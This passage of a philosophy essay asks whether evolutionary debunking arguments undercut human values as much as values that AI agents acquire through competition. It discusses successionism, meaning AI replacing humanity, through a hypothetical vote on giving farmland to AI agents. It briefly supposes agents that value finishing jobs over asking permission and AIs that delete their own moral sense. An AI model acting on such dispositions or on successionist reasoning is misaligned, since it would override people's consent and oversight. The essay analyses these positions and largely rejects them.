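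An AI could do the same to us, for example by starting from a belief in impartiality and pointing out that evolution explains our favouritism towards relatives. Humans and AIs are therefore equally entitled to start from their own convictions, and each can reasonably reject some of the other's values. This leaves open whether the disagreement should worry them.

### Cooperation with whom?

Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser defend morality without relying on a third factor. They hold that moral beliefs partly track facts about what sustains cooperation. Suppose a hunter hides meat from the rest of his band. If the others let him, more people will hide meat, and before long nobody will share. Someone who judges that he has done wrong has noticed a real threat to cooperation, and a band whose members notice such threats will probably do better than one whose members don't. If moral facts are partly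 facts of this kind, natural selection would have favoured sensitivity to them just as it favoured eyesight.

This is a kind of moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts. Copp (2012), in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, adds that a naturalist also regards their normativity, roughly their bearing on what we ought to do, as natural. Koon groups Sterelny and Fraser with Copp, whose naturalism is so thin that it may not count as realism. Street apparently thinks something similar, since the forum commenter Angra Mainyu quotes her as concluding that Copp's view isn't realist "in the sense targeted by the Darwinian Dilemma". So naturalists of this sort may escape the dilemma because they claim less than other realists do. But if moral facts are just facts about cooperation, a swindler who knows exactly what keeps people trusting one another, and uses this knowledge to rob them,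 knows the moral facts as well as anyone. We still have to explain why he should act differently.

The defence can take the same form for machines. AI agents might share a set of computers, where everyone's jobs fail if some agents keep memory they no longer need. If the members of some groups come to believe they ought to release it, more of their jobs succeed, and customers copy those agents. Their belief tracks a fact about what keeps them cooperating, as the band's belief about hidden meat does. But whether real competition would reward such beliefs is an open question. In some of the simulations described earlier, selection in large groups favoured agents that contributed little, which left everyone poor. Where this happens, the surviving dispositions don't reflect what sustains cooperation, so the defence doesn't apply to them. It presumably doesn't apply to every human disposition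 either, since human groups have always had members who take more than they give.

We also have to ask whose cooperation counts. One answer is that moral facts are relative to a group. Human norms would then be true of human groups and AI norms true of groups of AI agents, much as it is correct to drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France. Each set of values would be well founded within its own group. But an AI couldn't work out how to treat people just from knowing what keeps AI agents cooperating with each other, and that knowledge wouldn't give people a reason to adopt the agents' norms. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) returns to this difficulty, that knowing the facts doesn't settle what to do.

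The other answer is that moral facts concern cooperation among everyone who can cooperate, which would include humans and perhaps some AIs. Then there is a single set of moral facts, and an AI might know more of them than we do. We would have reason to take its advice about how to get along, as we might with an experienced mediator. But it could hardly recommend replacing people without their agreement as a way to cooperate with them.

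### Values that come from reasoning

A further defence gives up part of human morality to save the rest. In a 2012 paper, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer took up a problem from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He found it reasonable both to pursue one's own good and to treat everyone's good as equally important, and he saw no way to decide between the two when they conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that evolutionary explanations can settle the conflict. Evolution explains why we put ourselves and our families first, but they argue that it can't explain why anyone would accept that a stranger's good matters just as much. In their view, we accept this because we can reason. Our general ability to reason evolved because it was useful, and we can use it to discover moral truths even when knowing them doesn't help us survive or reproduce.

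In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) lists Derek Parfit and Michael Huemer among the philosophers who think we can reach some moral truths independently of our evolved biases, and Street, Joyce and Kahane among those who doubt it.

In reply, Kahane grants, for the sake of argument, that evolution explains partiality and doesn't explain impartial benevolence. But that principle only requires us to give everyone's good equal weight, without specifying what is good for anyone. To get any guidance from it, we have to add something like the belief that pain is bad. That belief is one of the easiest to debunk, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation debunks our partiality, it also debunks our belief about pain, and we would have to be impartial without knowing what is good for people.

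De Lazari-Radek and Singer want to debunk favouritism but keep the belief that pain is bad, and each way of saving that belief also saves the favouritism. Kahane thinks it is hopeless to say that evolution explains the favouritism but not the belief about pain. A tendency to put your own good first would be useless if you had no view about what your good was, so selection must have favoured the two together. They could say instead that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but many people will say that reason also confirms that they should put their children first. They could defend the belief about pain with a third-factor reply, but defenders of partiality can do the same. Or they could give up stance-independent moral truth, but then evolution would no longer debunk anything, including the favouritism.

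De Lazari-Radek and Singer's fallback is that if evolution explains every theory of what is good for people, no theory can claim to be better because it alone escapes debunking. They seem to think that we can then go on arguing about the theories as before. Kahane answers with a story about a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than resume their argument on equal terms. Likewise, if debunking leaves human and AI values equally unjustified, as the levelling conclusion holds, humans and AIs can't go back to comparing their values as before.

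An AI might say that it reached impartial benevolence by reflection and that competition had nothing to do with it. If the exemption applies to Singer, it applies to the AI too, because it depends on how someone came to hold a value, not on what they are made of. But the AI would have to rule out other explanations. It may have taken the belief from utilitarian writers, or its trainers may have rewarded answers that sounded fair-minded. In the first case its belief is no better founded than the utilitarians' own, and in the second it may have more to do with pleasing the trainers than with reflection. Kahane warns against "comforting just not so stories", in which people confidently declare that evolution couldn't have produced the values they like. People who build or admire an AI will be tempted to claim that competition couldn't have produced the values they like in it.

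Even if the AI reasoned its way to impartiality, it would still need a view about what is good for anyone. If it learned from human writing that pain is bad, its view has the same evolutionary history as ours. If it instead thinks that an agent's good consists in completing tasks, the obvious explanation is competition among agents. Kahane's objection therefore applies to the AI as much as to Singer, although an AI that had never been through competition might have less favouritism to get rid of.

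One reply to Kahane would favour beings that can suffer. When you burn your hand, you don't seem to infer from a general principle that the pain is bad. You seem to be directly aware that it is bad, and no evolutionary explanation can undermine that awareness. If that is right, anyone who feels pain has evidence about value that a machine without feelings can't have, however well it reasons. Kahane distinguishes awareness of what the pain is like from awareness that it is bad. Evolution could have given you the first and made you wrong about the second. He also finds it hard to see what direct awareness of an objective fact about badness would be, and his doubt is reasonable.

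### Where parity breaks down

None of these defences works for humans just because they are human. An AI could also use Enoch's form of argument, Vavova's presumption of innocence and the appeal to reason, so in form these defences treat human and AI values alike. The exceptions depend on facts about particular machines. Wielenberg's reply fails for an AI that talks about rights but can't suffer, and the appeal to cooperation fails for agents that won by exploiting cooperation. Direct awareness of pain, if it is evidence of anything, is evidence that only some beings have. For now these exceptions mostly favour human values, because we know that we suffer and nobody knows whether any machine does. They could disappear if we built machines that clearly met the conditions.

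A third-factor reply can also separate the two sets of values through its moral premise. Someone could consistently hold that human survival is good and that the continuation of AI lineages isn't, or the other way round. A successionist who wants the defence to work only for AIs has to hold that the survival of machines matters and that of people doesn't. She would need to argue for this on moral grounds, and her opponents could reply with their own moral beliefs, which she can no longer dismiss merely because they evolved.

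## Do different values from different selection histories discredit each other?

Vavova's defence allows humans and AIs each to start from their own convictions, and those convictions may conflict. The conflict might give both sides a reason for doubt, even if neither has any other reason to distrust its history. This second kind of debunking rests on contingency. The debunker claims that a different history would have produced different values, and that whoever held them would have been as sure of them as we are of ours. She doesn't have to claim that selection was indifferent to moral truth.

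Charles Darwin gave the classic example in *The Descent of Man*. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He believed that any social animal would acquire a conscience once it became intelligent enough, but that the content of that conscience would depend on the animal's inherited instincts. Mogensen reports that the hive-bee passage particularly upset Darwin's reviewers in 1871. Frances Cobbe complained that it reduced the moral sense to a "provincial prejudice", and an anonymous writer in the *Edinburgh Review* warned that the doctrine would destroy society if it became popular.

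### The whale's tail

Mogensen thinks that recent debunkers were wrong to drop this worry. Joyce and Street focus on the biological function of moral beliefs, which is the effect for which selection favoured them. But function doesn't explain everything about a trait. Whales and fish both use their tails to swim, yet a whale's tail is horizontal and a fish's is vertical. The horizontal tail gives whales no special advantage in the sea. They have it because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down, and selection could only modify the spines they inherited. Biologists call a species' line of descent its phylogeny, and Mogensen argues that parts of our moral outlook likewise depend on our phylogeny.

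He rejects the debunking arguments that rely on function alone. Biologists distinguish causes in the evolutionary past from causes that operate within an organism's own life, and a full explanation of a belief needs both. Even if a moral belief's truth played no part in its selection, as Joyce and Street argue, its truth might still matter when a person learns and reflects, so the debunker can't conclude that it is altogether irrelevant.

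Mogensen's case that human moral values are contingent rests partly on the emotional tendencies we share with chimpanzees and bonobos, and partly on the problems our moral rules solve. Many of those rules restrain individuals who try to dominate their group. Squirrel monkeys show little dominance within their groups, so an intelligent species descended from them might need different rules. Different rules needn't conflict, since each species could have rules about matters that never arise for the other. But people apply moral convictions well beyond the circumstances in which they were useful. For example, they condemn sex between siblings who use several forms of birth control, although the aversion presumably evolved because it protected offspring from inherited disease. Darwin's bees might likewise extend their convictions to humans and condemn us for sparing our brothers.

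Some moral disagreements come down to different views of the facts, or to bad reasoning by one side. Mogensen calls a disagreement "brute" when neither explains it, and he thinks humans already have such disagreements. In the 1950s Richard Brandt found that the Hopi tolerated treatment of animals that most white Americans thought cruel. Children tied captured birds with string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference, such as the belief that animals feel little pain, but found that the Hopi were more likely than other Americans to think animals resemble people. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser later found that rural Mayans in Chiapas, unlike Mayans who lived in cities, didn't think it worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act. The rural Mayans did agree that the person who acts is more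 responsible for causing the harm.

Mogensen admits that a hidden factual disagreement behind such cases is hard to rule out. But if moving from a village to a city can change a moral intuition, separate evolutionary histories probably can too.

### When does contingency matter?

Contingency isn't enough to discredit a belief. Mogensen imagines someone who studied probability passionately to impress a woman who was an expert in it. His intuitions about probability would have been worse if he had loved somebody else, but that is no reason to distrust them now.

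The philosopher G. A. Cohen was more troubled by his own case. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, partly because Europe seemed more romantic. Like other Oxford students, he came to believe that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean. Harvard students came to deny this, and Cohen realised that he probably would have too if he had gone there.

Mogensen, developing a suggestion from Roger White, uses disagreement to explain the difference. The lover of probability can say that with a different history he would have lacked training. Cohen can't say the Harvard students lacked training, since they were as clever and well taught as he was. So a contingent history threatens a belief only as much as disagreement with people who have the other history would.

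Intelligent bees don't exist, and White thinks that a merely hypothetical opponent is no threat, because someone could always disagree with us, whether we are right or wrong. Mogensen replies with a story about a restaurant bill. You work out that each person in your party of eighteen owes $43. Your seventeen companions, all experts at mental arithmetic, each get $45, so you should doubt your answer. Now suppose that you foresaw this and used a ray gun to change their minds before they had finished. Nobody disagrees with you, but you shouldn't feel any more confident, because the disagreement is missing for a reason unrelated to who is right. Mogensen thinks the bees' disagreement is missing for the same kind of reason, since only accidents of evolution kept them from existing.

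The comparison is imperfect because you know that your companions are good at arithmetic and what they would have said, whereas nobody knows that intelligent bees would be good at ethics. For every imaginary species that would condemn us, there may also be another that would agree with us. Mogensen therefore needs to show that the bees' intuitions would deserve some weight even if we had no evidence that they were reliable.

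### Does a stranger's intuition count?

Ralph Wedgwood says that another person's different values don't by themselves discredit yours. You may base a moral belief directly on your own intuition, he argues, but not on someone else's. You can only learn that she has the intuition, and this isn't evidence about morality until you have reason to think her reliable. Richard Foley and Allan Gibbard argue instead that people who trust themselves should also trust those who resemble them, because we learned most of our concepts from other people and our minds work in similar ways. Mogensen notes that this argument gives us no reason to trust an alien species.

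Mogensen's own principle applies to everyone. If you believe something based on a moral intuition, and then learn that someone else believes the contrary based on hers, you have a reason to doubt your belief, though other evidence may outweigh that reason. He supports this by arguing that you are entitled to trust your own intuitions without first proving that they are reliable, and that an intuition isn't better evidence merely because it is yours.

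To support the first step against Wedgwood, he imagines someone who reads about a runaway trolley and judges that a bystander may divert it. She gets a glass of water, reads the case again, and now judges that the bystander may not. It would be odd for her to favour the second intuition just because it is her current one. She should suspend judgement, which suggests that her earlier intuition counts even though she has no record of its reliability.

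Wedgwood also has an example that supports his view. If someone told him that he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to deteriorate. Mogensen agrees that he should, but thinks this is because Wedgwood knows a great deal about his present self and almost nothing about what will happen to him before he changes his mind. By contrast, the woman who went for a glass of water knows everything relevant that happened in between, and none of it favours either answer.

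For the second step, Mogensen borrows a case from Derek Parfit. Surgeons transplant half of your brain into another body, and the patient who wakes up has your character and memories and thinks that the bystander may divert the trolley. If the surgeons also succeed with the other half, two such patients wake up, and on many theories of personal identity neither is you. It would be bizarre if the success of the second operation made the first patient's intuition worthless as evidence.

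This is a good argument against giving weight to identity as such. It is weaker against Foley and Gibbard, because the patient's mind closely resembles yours, and someone who trusts only minds like her own can still trust the patient. Mogensen considers whether psychological continuity matters, and objects that we would then gain reasons to trust a speaker merely by gullibly believing her. But continuity through memory and testimony isn't the same as having similar faculties. His case for trusting people is therefore stronger than his case for trusting bees, and AI agents may be more like the bees in this respect.

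### What changes when the other party exists

White's complaint about hypothetical opponents wouldn't apply to an actual population of AI agents. We could ask the agents what they think and try to find out whether a disagreement with them was brute. They might favour replacing people because they had false beliefs about how people live, in which case the remedy would be to correct those beliefs. Or they might be disposed to compete with people but have no view about whether they ought to, in which case they wouldn't be contradicting us.

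We would also know something about why they disagreed, and Mogensen thinks this affects how much a disagreement should change our views. If a father says that his daughter plays the violin beautifully, you can discount his opinion when his love for her explains it. Similarly, if agents think that finishing a job matters more than asking permission, and customers dropped the agents that thought otherwise, we have a reason to discount the remaining agents' opinion. But the agents can discount our loyalty to our families for the same reason. Once each side learns that the other's history explains its intuitions, it has less reason to attribute the disagreement to carelessness or stupidity.

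The number of dissenters can be misleading. The seventeen diners matter because each of them did the sum separately. A million copies of one agent haven't each worked out an answer independently, and in Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment the surviving agents often all descended from a single founder. Agreement among such agents should count for little more than one agent's opinion.

Whether disagreement discredits both sides equally depends on how reliable each was to begin with. Suppose a human and an AI independently answer a moral question with ten possible answers, only one of which is right. Each answer is equally likely to be the right one, the human and the AI are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. They will disagree half the time. When they do, each is right in 42 per cent of cases, and both are wrong in the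 remaining 16 per cent. Each should therefore lower its confidence in its own answer from 70 to 42 per cent.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Reliability before the disagreement | Chance that the human is right after it | Chance that the AI is right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Human 70%, AI 70% | 42% | 42% |
| Human 70%, AI 90% | 19% | 74% |
| Human 70%, AI guesses (10%) | 70% | 3% |
| Both guess (10%) | 10% | 10% |

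The second row is the one a successionist wants. If we knew that AIs were better judges of morality than we are, we should side with them when we disagreed. But she still can't show that AIs are better judges by relying on the human judgements she has discredited.

The last two rows show that the two kinds of debunking aren't cumulative. A guess is as likely to differ from your answer when you are right as when you are wrong, so disagreement with someone who is guessing is no evidence that you are wrong. If selection has made moral intuitions worthless as evidence in both AIs and people, then an AI's dissent can't discredit human values any further. If intuitions still carry some evidential weight, disagreement between humans and AIs counts against the values of both. If both are equally reliable, the levelling conclusion then follows for the disputed beliefs, and neither side gains a reason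 to defer to the other.

The argument from disagreement applies to more views of morality than the argument from function does. Kahane holds that evolutionary debunking threatens only people who believe in stance-independent moral truth. Mogensen sees no reason why the significance of disagreement should depend on whether the truth is stance-independent. The exchange rate between the yen and the pound depends on human conventions, while the cause of a prehistoric mass extinction doesn't, yet we should take a well-informed person's dissent equally seriously about both. So a defender of human values can't answer the argument from disagreement merely by saying that morality depends on attitudes.

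She can avoid this argument if morality is relative in a stronger sense, which Max Kölbel has defended. On his view, two people can contradict each other without either being mistaken, as when one finds rollercoasters fun and the other doesn't. Human and AI values could then both be correct from their own perspectives, and neither party would improve its beliefs by giving up its values. Mogensen suggests that his argument may instead count against this kind of relativism. If the relativism is true, though, it would protect both sets of values equally.

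### How different would the values be?

Debunking from contingency affects only values that would have been different under another history. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks there may be fewer of these than people suppose. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he responded to the fear that competition among many AIs will destroy everything humans value by arguing that competition produced human values. Friendship and affection bring help in times of trouble, curiosity and play lead animals to explore, and anger and envy restrain cheats and would-be tyrants. Cultures then turned these drives into ideals such as honour and justice, which help large groups cooperate. If these values solve problems that any society of competing agents will face, societies of AIs may develop similar values.

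Millidge says this requires agents that have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with one another, remember who cheated, and have limited computing power. He regards a rule like "thou shalt not steal" as a shortcut for creatures that can't work out every time whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that could always work it out might cooperate for as long as it benefited and have nothing that a moral philosopher would call values. AIs that can merge, or that are much stronger than everyone else, might not need the rules either.

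Commenters on the published transcript were sceptical. One argued that evolution could have used several different means to get humans to reproduce, and might have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from treating her well only for one's own benefit, since someone with only the second motive will betray her once the benefit ends. A third could imagine machines trusting one another but saw no reason to expect them to trust humans. In a reply, someone who appears to be Millidge conceded much of this, saying that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AIs needn't involve humans.

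The example of the crab's leg is a good answer to Millidge, because a crab's leg and a mouse's leg have the same function. Millidge shows that our values have causes that make sense. This makes our values less accidental than people sometimes think, but it doesn't show that any reason favours them over the alternatives, since the whale's tail also has causes that make sense.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) goes further than Millidge and proposes that AIs may acquire something like human morality by convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits because they face similar conditions, as sharks and dolphins both evolved streamlined bodies. She suggests that any social species is likely to forbid killing members of the group, because groups without that rule tend to die out. Such norms might not exist independently of all agents, but she thinks they would be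 robust enough that any rational agents who had to cooperate to survive would accept them.

Her example also shows the limits of convergence. Dolphins and sharks evolved the same general shape because both live in the sea, but dolphins have horizontal tails and sharks have vertical ones because their ancestors differed. Moral convergence could be similarly partial. Darwin's bees cooperate superbly, yet they kill their brothers. Humans and AIs might both forbid killing members of the group but disagree about who belongs to it, which is the disagreement that matters most if AIs are to succeed us.

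Sekatskaya raises the difficulty that an advanced AI may be able to rewrite itself, so it could delete its moral sense once it no longer needed people. She answers with an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us from caring about babies. We would refuse to take it even for a reward, because we care about babies now. An AI that truly identified with its moral sense might refuse to delete it for the same reason, although she thinks this would require us to stop controlling AIs by force and to give them rights. Such a refusal may explain how an AI's values could last, but it is no evidence that they are right, since a creature with Darwin's bee morality would also refuse a pill that made it spare its brothers.

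Mogensen too thinks that contingency has limits. Eyes vary enormously between species, but they all count as eyes because they are for seeing. Similarly, if moral systems count as moral because they promote cooperation within a group, then all of them will probably require some benevolence or impartiality. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion from language, arguing that we can't disagree with someone about right and wrong unless we also agree on a good deal, since otherwise we would be talking about different things. These arguments restrict only what we can call a morality. AI agents could still have goals that involve no benevolence, though those goals wouldn't amount to a rival morality.

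Mogensen lists beliefs about property, obligations to relatives, equality and self-government among those most likely to depend on our ancestry. He speculates that concern for everyone's good might not depend on ancestry in this way, if careful reflection leads any creature with some sympathy to extend that sympathy more widely. A successionist could use this against people who put humanity first. But an impartial concern for everyone would include the people she proposes to replace, and it would favour AI values only if the AIs had that concern.

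### What would agreement show?

Suppose that humans and AIs turned out to agree about some moral question. If disagreement between them is a reason for doubt, agreement ought to be reassuring, and sometimes it would be. Take the two judges again, who choose among ten answers and are each right 70 per cent of the time. They agree when both are right, or when both happen to make the same mistake, so the probability of agreement is

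0.7 × 0.7 + 9 × (0.3 / 9)² = 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50.

Two guessers would agree with probability 0.10. Two good judges agree with probability 0.50, which is five times as likely. When two good judges agree, their answer is right 98 per cent of the time, because both are right in 0.49 of that 0.50.

But there is a third possibility, which is that selection pushes both judges to the same answer whatever the truth is. Then they always agree. If we began by thinking the three possibilities equally likely, agreement should leave us with these probabilities:

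- good judgement: 0.50 / 1.60 ≈ 31 per cent
- guessing: 0.10 / 1.60 ≈ 6 per cent
- pressure towards one answer: 1.00 / 1.60 ≈ 63 per cent

The probability that the shared answer is right is 37.5 per cent. If we could rule out the pressure, leaving only the first two possibilities, it would be about 83 per cent. Perfect agreement over many questions would lower the probability further, since good judges with independent faults should disagree quite often.

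Convergent evolution is a pressure of this kind. If every lasting society has to discourage killing within the group, humans and AIs will agree that such killing is wrong, whether or not it is wrong in any further sense. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that this pressure leads towards the truth, but the agreement would add nothing to their defence.

AIs that learn from human writing aren't independent judges, because they may be repeating what people told them. Suppose a human answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and an AI copies her answer nine times out of ten and otherwise judges for itself, with the same accuracy. They will agree about 96 per cent of the time. When they agree, they will be right about 71 per cent of the time, so the human learns almost nothing from the AI's agreement.

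Better evidence would come from AIs that had never learned morality from people and had competed under conditions unlike those our ancestors faced. Their agreement with us would be the strongest evidence if it concerned a belief that had given neither them nor us an advantage, because a shared source or a shared selection pressure could not then easily explain it.

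## If neither set of values is objectively justified, may humans still prefer their own?

Humans and AIs may never agree, and neither side may ever learn that the other is the better judge. Suppose the levelling conclusion is true, so neither set of values is better justified than the other. Ruth, who has two grandchildren, can vote on a proposal to hand the world's farmland to a population of AI agents for their data centres. Nobody alive would suffer, but no more children would be born. Ruth wants to vote no because she hopes her grandchildren will have children. Would she be making a mistake?

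That depends on what morality is, and the main theories give her quite different answers.

### What each theory leaves Ruth with

A moral realist who accepts the debunking argument still thinks that one future may be far better than the other, even though she can't tell which. One may be better even if neither is better justified, just as two sealed envelopes may contain different amounts of money. Ruth's vote might therefore be a terrible mistake, but so might a yes vote or an abstention. The ancient sceptics faced a similar problem. They suspended judgement about what was really good and went on following their feelings and local customs. Ruth can do the same, as long as she doesn't claim to know that she is right.

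Joyce is an error theorist, so he thinks there are no moral truths to know. Debunking can't establish this, but he argues for it separately in his 2001 book *The Myth of Morality*. He says that when people call an act wrong, they mean that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. But he thinks a person's reasons depend, roughly, on her desires, so nothing has the authority that people attribute to morality. On this theory Ruth has no moral right to vote no and no duty to vote yes, because nobody has any moral rights or duties. But she still wants great-grandchildren, and voting no is a way to get them.

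Joyce also suggests that people might keep moral thinking as a useful fiction. If someone offers Ruth money for her vote, the thought that accepting would be wicked may stop her from taking a bribe she would regret. AI agents could presumably use moral fictions of their own.

Street rejects stance-independent truths about value but still thinks people have reasons. On her constructivist view, something is a reason for you if the judgement that it is one would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of your other value judgements, together with the facts. People can therefore be mistaken about their reasons. If Ruth votes no only because she thinks the agents would torture people, and they wouldn't, she is wrong about her reasons. And if she thinks it vital that her grandchildren eat, and knows that they can't eat without farmland, she can't coherently say that she has no reason to protect farmland.

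On this view, Ruth's reasons follow from the values selection gave her as a starting point, so selection doesn't discredit those values. The same goes for any AI agent that really values things. Human and AI values are then each justified for those who hold them, which makes the levelling conclusion much less gloomy. On Street's account, though, reasons belong to individuals, not species. A person who cared more about intelligence than about people, and still did after thinking it through, would have reason to vote yes.

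Street's view has an implication that most people find very hard to accept. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has made no mistakes about the facts or in his reasoning, and none of his other values conflicts with this one. On Street's view, he has most reason to torture people, and she accepts this conclusion.

She defends it by arguing that such characters are much stranger than they first seem. The real Caligula was human and probably wanted affection and safety too, which his cruelty put at risk, so he may well have had reason to stop. Street treats a famous example of Derek Parfit's similarly. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony on Tuesday than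 mild pain on Wednesday. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that if the man begins to mind pain at midnight, when Tuesday arrives, he is less like one foolish man than like two people with opposed interests. Chappell thinks Street has overlooked another way to understand the case.

Street can also say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop Caligula, and that his reason to torture us doesn't give us a reason to let him.

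This second reply works equally well against machines, but the first is less comforting when applied to them. Nearly every human has a mixture of concerns, so we can usually find something in a cruel person to appeal to. An AI agent that competition had shaped for a single purpose might have only one concern. If it wanted only farmland, Street would have to say that it had reason to take the land, and Ruth could say only that she had reason to prevent it.

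Expressivists such as Gibbard and Simon Blackburn can say more, because they think that calling something wrong expresses an attitude towards it. Gibbard takes the attitude to be a kind of plan. On his view, if Ruth thinks she should vote no, she plans to vote no. If she thinks the agents shouldn't take the farmland, she plans to leave it alone in the imaginary case where she is one of them. She also plans to torture nobody in the case where she is Caligula. She can therefore say that Caligula ought to stop, and mean it, even if nothing she says could persuade him to.

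Blackburn's version bears directly on the levelling conclusion. Suppose someone says that cruelty is wrong only because we disapprove of it. Blackburn treats this as a moral claim, though it sounds like a theory about morality, and he rejects it because the victim's suffering is what makes cruelty wrong. Similarly, if someone tells Ruth that the agents' future would be just as good as hers, an expressivist will take this as a moral claim, which Ruth can reject. The agents can reject her claims in the same way.

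Parfit thought all this left out what was important. According to the review *Peter Singer, ed. Does Anything Really Matter?* (2018), he argued that if expressivism were true, nothing would really matter. Street and Blackburn replied to him in the book under review, *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017). In her chapter, "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", Street agrees that nothing really matters if "really" means "regardless of what anyone cares about". But Ruth's grandchildren don't have to matter in that sense for her to have reason to protect them. Someone who shares Parfit's view will find this answer hollow. Even so, his charge doesn't favour the agents, because if nothing really matters, their success doesn't either.

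### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls human values arbitrary may mean that they could have been different, that nothing justifies them to a reasoner who doesn't already share them, or that we may drop them whenever we like. None of these claims follows from another, but people often argue from the first to the third.

Mogensen's student of probability might never have taken up the subject, but its proofs are valid for every reader, whatever her values. A father would have had a different daughter, or none, if he had caught a later bus on the night he met his wife. That doesn't entitle him to exchange her for another child. Nor is he entitled to stop caring about her because he couldn't prove to a stranger that she deserves more of the stranger's attention than other children do.

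The inferences fail in the other direction too. Perhaps every species that can be injured is bound to evolve a hatred of injury, but a mind that felt nothing would still have no reason to share it. Perhaps every animal that eats berries is bound to dislike bitter ones, yet people who teach themselves to enjoy coffee do nothing wrong. And anyone with a stopwatch can find the quickest route to Ruth's office, but she may still take the scenic one.

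The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about this in a 2008 post called "The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?", which readers later debated again in the thread *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality*. He imagines creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose size is a prime number. To them, a heap of 38 is terrible, two heaps of 19 are splendid, and music is pointless because it sorts no pebbles. Yudkowsky calls their standard "p-right", and he thinks that we and the Pebblesorters needn't disagree about any fact, since both can accept that two heaps of 19 are p-right and that kindness is right.

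Yudkowsky counts something as arbitrary when we expect a justification for it and don't find one. Sorting pebbles is arbitrary by human standards, and kindness is arbitrary by the standards of his imagined Pebblesorters. He sides with human morality, and insists that he does so because it is right, not because it is human.

Many readers objected that a Pebblesorter could make the same speech by adding "p-" to the moral words. In the later thread, one participant says Yudkowsky can only mean that the Pebblesorters' morality is "h-inferior", or worse by human standards. Another replies that the prefix is as unnecessary as writing "h-Boston" for Boston, because humans have already settled what the word means. A third asks why the standard shouldn't be called "EY-right", after Yudkowsky's initials, since humans don't all share one morality.

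The critics are right that the speech is symmetrical, so it can't justify human morality to a Pebblesorter. But Yudkowsky doesn't think any argument would persuade every possible mind, and the symmetry gives humans no reason to start sorting pebbles. The complaint about "EY-right" is harder to answer, because some people would vote to hand over the farmland. Unless Ruth can show that these people have misunderstood their own values, she can only say that the proposal conflicts with her values and those of people who agree with her, not with *human* values.

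One participant tried to find a neutral justification for human morality. He suggested that it approximates mathematical truths about well-being and cooperation, and that cooperation makes further cooperation possible, whereas a heap of pebbles doesn't help anyone build another. Another participant replied, much as Millidge's commenters had, that an AI could cooperate for the sake of paperclips without valuing friendship for its own sake. The first participant later withdrew his suggestion as an account of what Yudkowsky meant.

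Morality may be objective even if it has no neutral justification. Aeon's *Ethical values can be both objective and yet without a foundation* argues that some parts of morality explain others, but that nothing outside morality supports the whole. If this is right, Ruth couldn't justify her values without relying on any values, even if her morality were the true one. But the argument doesn't show which morality is true, and a Pebblesorter could make a similar argument about heaps.

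### Should humans be indifferent, or let the winners decide?

To say that it doesn't matter who wins is to rank the human and AI futures as equally good, which is as much a value judgement as ranking either one higher. If debunking has removed the justification for every value judgement, it has removed the justification for this one too. So debunking can't justify telling Ruth that she may as well stay at home because it doesn't matter who wins.

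An error theorist will reject all three rankings. On this view, neither future is better, but they aren't equally good either, just as the number seven is neither heavier than the number eight nor as heavy. It doesn't follow that Ruth should feel nothing about the vote, because that "should" makes the kind of claim the error theorist rejects. Learning where her values came from might make Ruth stop caring, as visiting a slaughterhouse puts some people off meat. But her feelings would have changed without her discovering that she had been wrong to care.

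Other people conclude that humans should give way to whichever values win. This assumes that winning values deserve to prevail, which is another value judgement. It is an especially odd one for a debunker, who began by saying that success in a competition is no sign of merit. Even if Ruth were certain that the agents would eventually get the farmland, that wouldn't give her a reason to help them, just as a flood forecast wouldn't give her a reason to open the floodgates.

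A subtler argument for letting selection decide is that nobody then imposes their will on the future. C. S. Lewis raised the underlying worry in *The Abolition of Man*, where he imagined a generation with the power to fix the values of everyone who came later. Lewis believed in an objective moral order, which he called the Tao. Parents who believe in the Tao pass on values that bind them too, but Lewis thought that "conditioners" who no longer believed in it would be tyrants, forcing their own impulses on their descendants. Humans who tried to make human values prevail, without believing those values were objectively right, would seem to be conditioners of this kind.

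In *On the Abolition of Man*, an essay on Lewis, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that this argument, if it worked, would apply to every parent. Lewis describes a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet to die for one's country. If there is no Tao, whatever the father teaches comes from his own will, and the same would be true if he taught the boy to be kind. A young child has no settled values for a parent to consult. So either all upbringing is tyranny, or Lewis defines tyranny too broadly.

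Carlsmith thinks Lewis has confused choosing who will exist with changing someone who already does. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to be alive. Diverting the boulder isn't like breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain. Bob also isn't a slave just because you foresaw what he would want. He can think about his choices for as long as he likes, and he will act on his own values. If people were slaves whenever their values had causes, everyone would be a slave, including people whose values came from blind evolution.

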